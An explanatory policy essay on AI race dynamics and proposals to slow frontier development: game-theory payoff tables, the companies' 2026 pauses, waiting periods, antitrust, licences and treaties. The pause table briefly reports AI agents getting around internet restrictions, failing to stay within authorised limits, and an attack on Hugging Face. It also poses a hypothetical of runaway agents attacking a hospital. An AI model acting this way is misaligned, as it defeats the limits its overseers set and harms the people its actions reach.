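### Why neither company slows down alone

Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. In the table below, two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is, first for company A and then for company B.

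| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B slows down, A gets 6 by slowing down too but 8 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing down but 3 by racing. Whatever B does, A does better by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 3, although each would get 6 if both slowed down.

Racing always gains a company 2 points, so a penalty of more than 2 points would make slowing down the better choice. If the government catches only half of the companies that race, the penalty has to be more than 4 points. In general, the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty must exceed 2, so weaker verification requires a larger penalty.

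But the companies may value these outcomes differently. Suppose each believes that racing is dangerous even for the winner, so that racing against a slower rival is worth 5 instead of 8. Each would then rather slow down if the other does (6 is more than 5), but would still race if the other does (3 is more than 1). Good evidence that the other company has slowed down would be enough, without a penalty. These payoffs fit Amodei's fears better than the first table does, which fits Trump's view that the winner takes everything. If Amodei's rivals share his fears, embedded evaluators who could confirm what each company was doing might achieve a great deal.

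More than two companies are competing, and one that refuses to join can undo an agreement among the rest. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Companies that compete for years can usually answer a broken promise by breaking their own, which makes cheating less attractive. The threat of retaliation deters a company much less if it expects recursive self-improvement to give it a lead nobody can overcome.

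Earlier proposals faced the same difficulty. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress Into Their Responsible Scaling Policies?* suggests that each company work out how fast it can safely advance and promise to go no faster, unless it would fall behind a clearly less cautious competitor. The exception is understandable, but two companies that each consider the other less cautious would both use it. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers pause together when tests find dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that a developer should pause in that situation, but agreement in principle has evidently not been enough to solve the problem.

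### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their work on their own in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) covers its August pause. The Press Trust of India reported its September pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), and Reuters reported its cancelled release in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The main accounts of Anthropic's delays are The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) and a critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

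| Company | When | What it held back | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February to June | General release of its Mythos models | Their hacking ability |
| OpenAI | August | Some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face and the need for stronger controls |
| OpenAI | September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | An agent had got around internet restrictions |
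| OpenAI | October | Planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |
| Anthropic | November to January | The start of training for its next model, by at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

Most of these pauses protected the company as well as the public. A developer whose agents attack strangers faces lawsuits and angry governments, so it may pause to protect itself. The pauses therefore don't show that companies would slow down if the benefit went mostly to others.

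Anthropic's training delay is better evidence that they might, because the company says no incident caused it. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would lose about half its lead. It moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow, and found and fixed over 18,000 security problems. But it continued smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the lost time.

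Tech Trenches also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that Anthropic will decide when its safety work is good enough to continue. An embedded evaluator could check both the date and the safety work, if Anthropic agreed to let them report their findings.

Anthropic had already disclosed a training delay of more than a month among the investor risks in its October prospectus. It also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue. This is the outcome in the table in which A slows down and B races. The shares rose by 7–8% on 30 November, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

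### What a waiting period would do

Anthropic now also waits 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on more capable models. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away, and a simple calculation supports the comparison.

During the wait, the company can still use its older models, so it does not lose the whole 14 days. If the new model makes research *g* times as fast, the company spends *w* days on work that would otherwise have taken *w*/*g* days. The wait therefore costs

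*w*(1 − 1/*g*) days

| How much faster the new model makes research | Time lost to a 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The wait slows progress very little when AI adds little to research, and much more when the feedback loop is strong. A low-regret measure should work this way, and the regulator would not need to measure the acceleration factor to get this effect. The wait also limits how often a model can help build its successor. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four.

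However, someone has to decide which models are new enough to count. A company could get around the wait by making many improvements too small to trigger it, or by describing capability research as safety work. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic has not said that anyone checks its 14-day period or records which jobs use the new model. A limit on the number of generations would also offer little protection if a single generation brought an enormous jump in capability.

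### Letting competitors cooperate

American antitrust law could stop companies from agreeing on any of this. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products looks like one. Good intentions may not help, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an argument by an engineers' association that price competition between its members would endanger public safety. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust when he signed the July letter, and Amodei accepts that some useful coordination would be "legally challenging".

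The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not plan to challenge an agreement, but that would not stop a customer from suing. Congress could exempt such agreements from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence in antitrust cases if they join a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence, although a president who opposes a slowdown is unlikely to approve one.

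Antitrust clearance would let companies agree to slow down but would not make them keep the agreement. In the first payoff table, each company would still gain 2 points by cheating. A broad exemption could also let companies agree on prices or keep out new competitors, so officials would need to limit it to safety measures and watch how companies used it.

### Licences and government contracts

A licence would change companies' incentives directly, because a company that raced without one would be breaking the law. Amodei's November outline proposes something close to a licence, since it would let the government block dangerous models and impose a wait. But Congress would have to pass it, and the agency would need the skills and information that CAISI now lacks. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that required risk assessments would restrain a company that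 wanted to evade them, since Anthropic itself has one safety framework for California and another for its own use.

Anthropic's lobbying has also been more cautious than Amodei's essay. A draft bill it had been promoting to Congress, which leaked in October, would let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. A speed-up in research would probably not meet that standard. One of the company's policy staff later promised to revise how the draft would affect state laws.

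The new Democratic majorities in Congress may pass stronger legislation but may face resistance from the White House (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to go much further than Amodei, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI (Common Dreams, 2026, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough*).

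The government could act sooner as a customer, by buying AI only from companies that observe a waiting period and let someone verify it. This would reward slowing down, but perhaps not enough. If a company gains 2 points by racing and government contracts are worth 1, it will race and give up the contracts. The armed forces and intelligence agencies also want the best models available, so they would be under pressure to make an exception for whichever company was ahead.

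### Export controls and a treaty

If export controls keep China from getting enough advanced chips, American companies can slow down without losing their lead. Amodei supports three bills to tighten the controls. But the controls don't reduce competition between American companies, and Chinese leaders may be less willing to limit their own research while the United States is trying to hold China back.

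A treaty could restrain both countries. In June, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, citing past agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa did not believe the proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

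The missile treaty is encouraging in one way, because the United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors watch each other destroy weapons. But a missile is easier to identify than a forbidden experiment, which may run on the same chips as a customer's chatbot. The talks also took six years, from 1981 to 1987, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. If automated research accelerates as quickly as Chan and colleagues think it might, governments would need to have the verification methods and most of the treaty text ready in advance.

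The United States and China now have somewhere to discuss this. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

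The incident channel could be useful even if the two countries never agree to slow down. If runaway agents from an American company attacked a Chinese hospital, Washington could use it to explain quickly that it had not ordered the attack. But the channel doesn't limit research or let either side inspect the other's data centres. IFP wants the two governments to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of checking them. They could start small, such as by agreeing which incidents to report and how soon.

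### What slowing down could cost

The most painful consequence of slowing down would be medicines that arrive too late. Amodei takes this seriously, partly because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. IFP replies that companies could move chips from automated AI research to medical research, so patients might even benefit. This is convincing for discoveries that today's models could help to make, but some cures may depend on better models and would come later. How much later depends on the policy. In the calculation above, a 90-day wait sets research back by eight days if the new model makes research 10% faster, whereas an indefinite ban could set it back by decades.

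Trump objects that China would not slow down too. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Freedom Bunker mentions that a Chinese model released on 4 November scored within a point of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index, although such comparisons leave out unreleased models. Suppose the lead is eight months, or about 240 days. If each new model makes research 10% faster, about 29 waits of 90 days would use up the lead. If each one doubles the speed of research, five waits would use up nearly all of it. A waiting period would therefore use up little of the lead while the feedback loop is weak. If the loop became strong, the United States would have to choose between two serious dangers, unless China had also agreed to wait.

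Other opponents worry more about who would gain power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would control AI. He also argues that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic could easily afford tests and waiting periods that might ruin a smaller company trying to catch up.

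The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News cites, is less worried that the companies will capture their regulator, because capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, while the public is already arguing about AI and distrusts the industry. The leaked bill gives some reason to doubt this, since Anthropic had been promoting it privately. Congress could reduce the risk by applying the rules only to frontier models, requiring the regulator to publish its reasons whenever it blocks a model, and letting companies appeal to a court. A small company would then have to comply only once its models were among the most capable, when they could be as dangerous as anyone else's.
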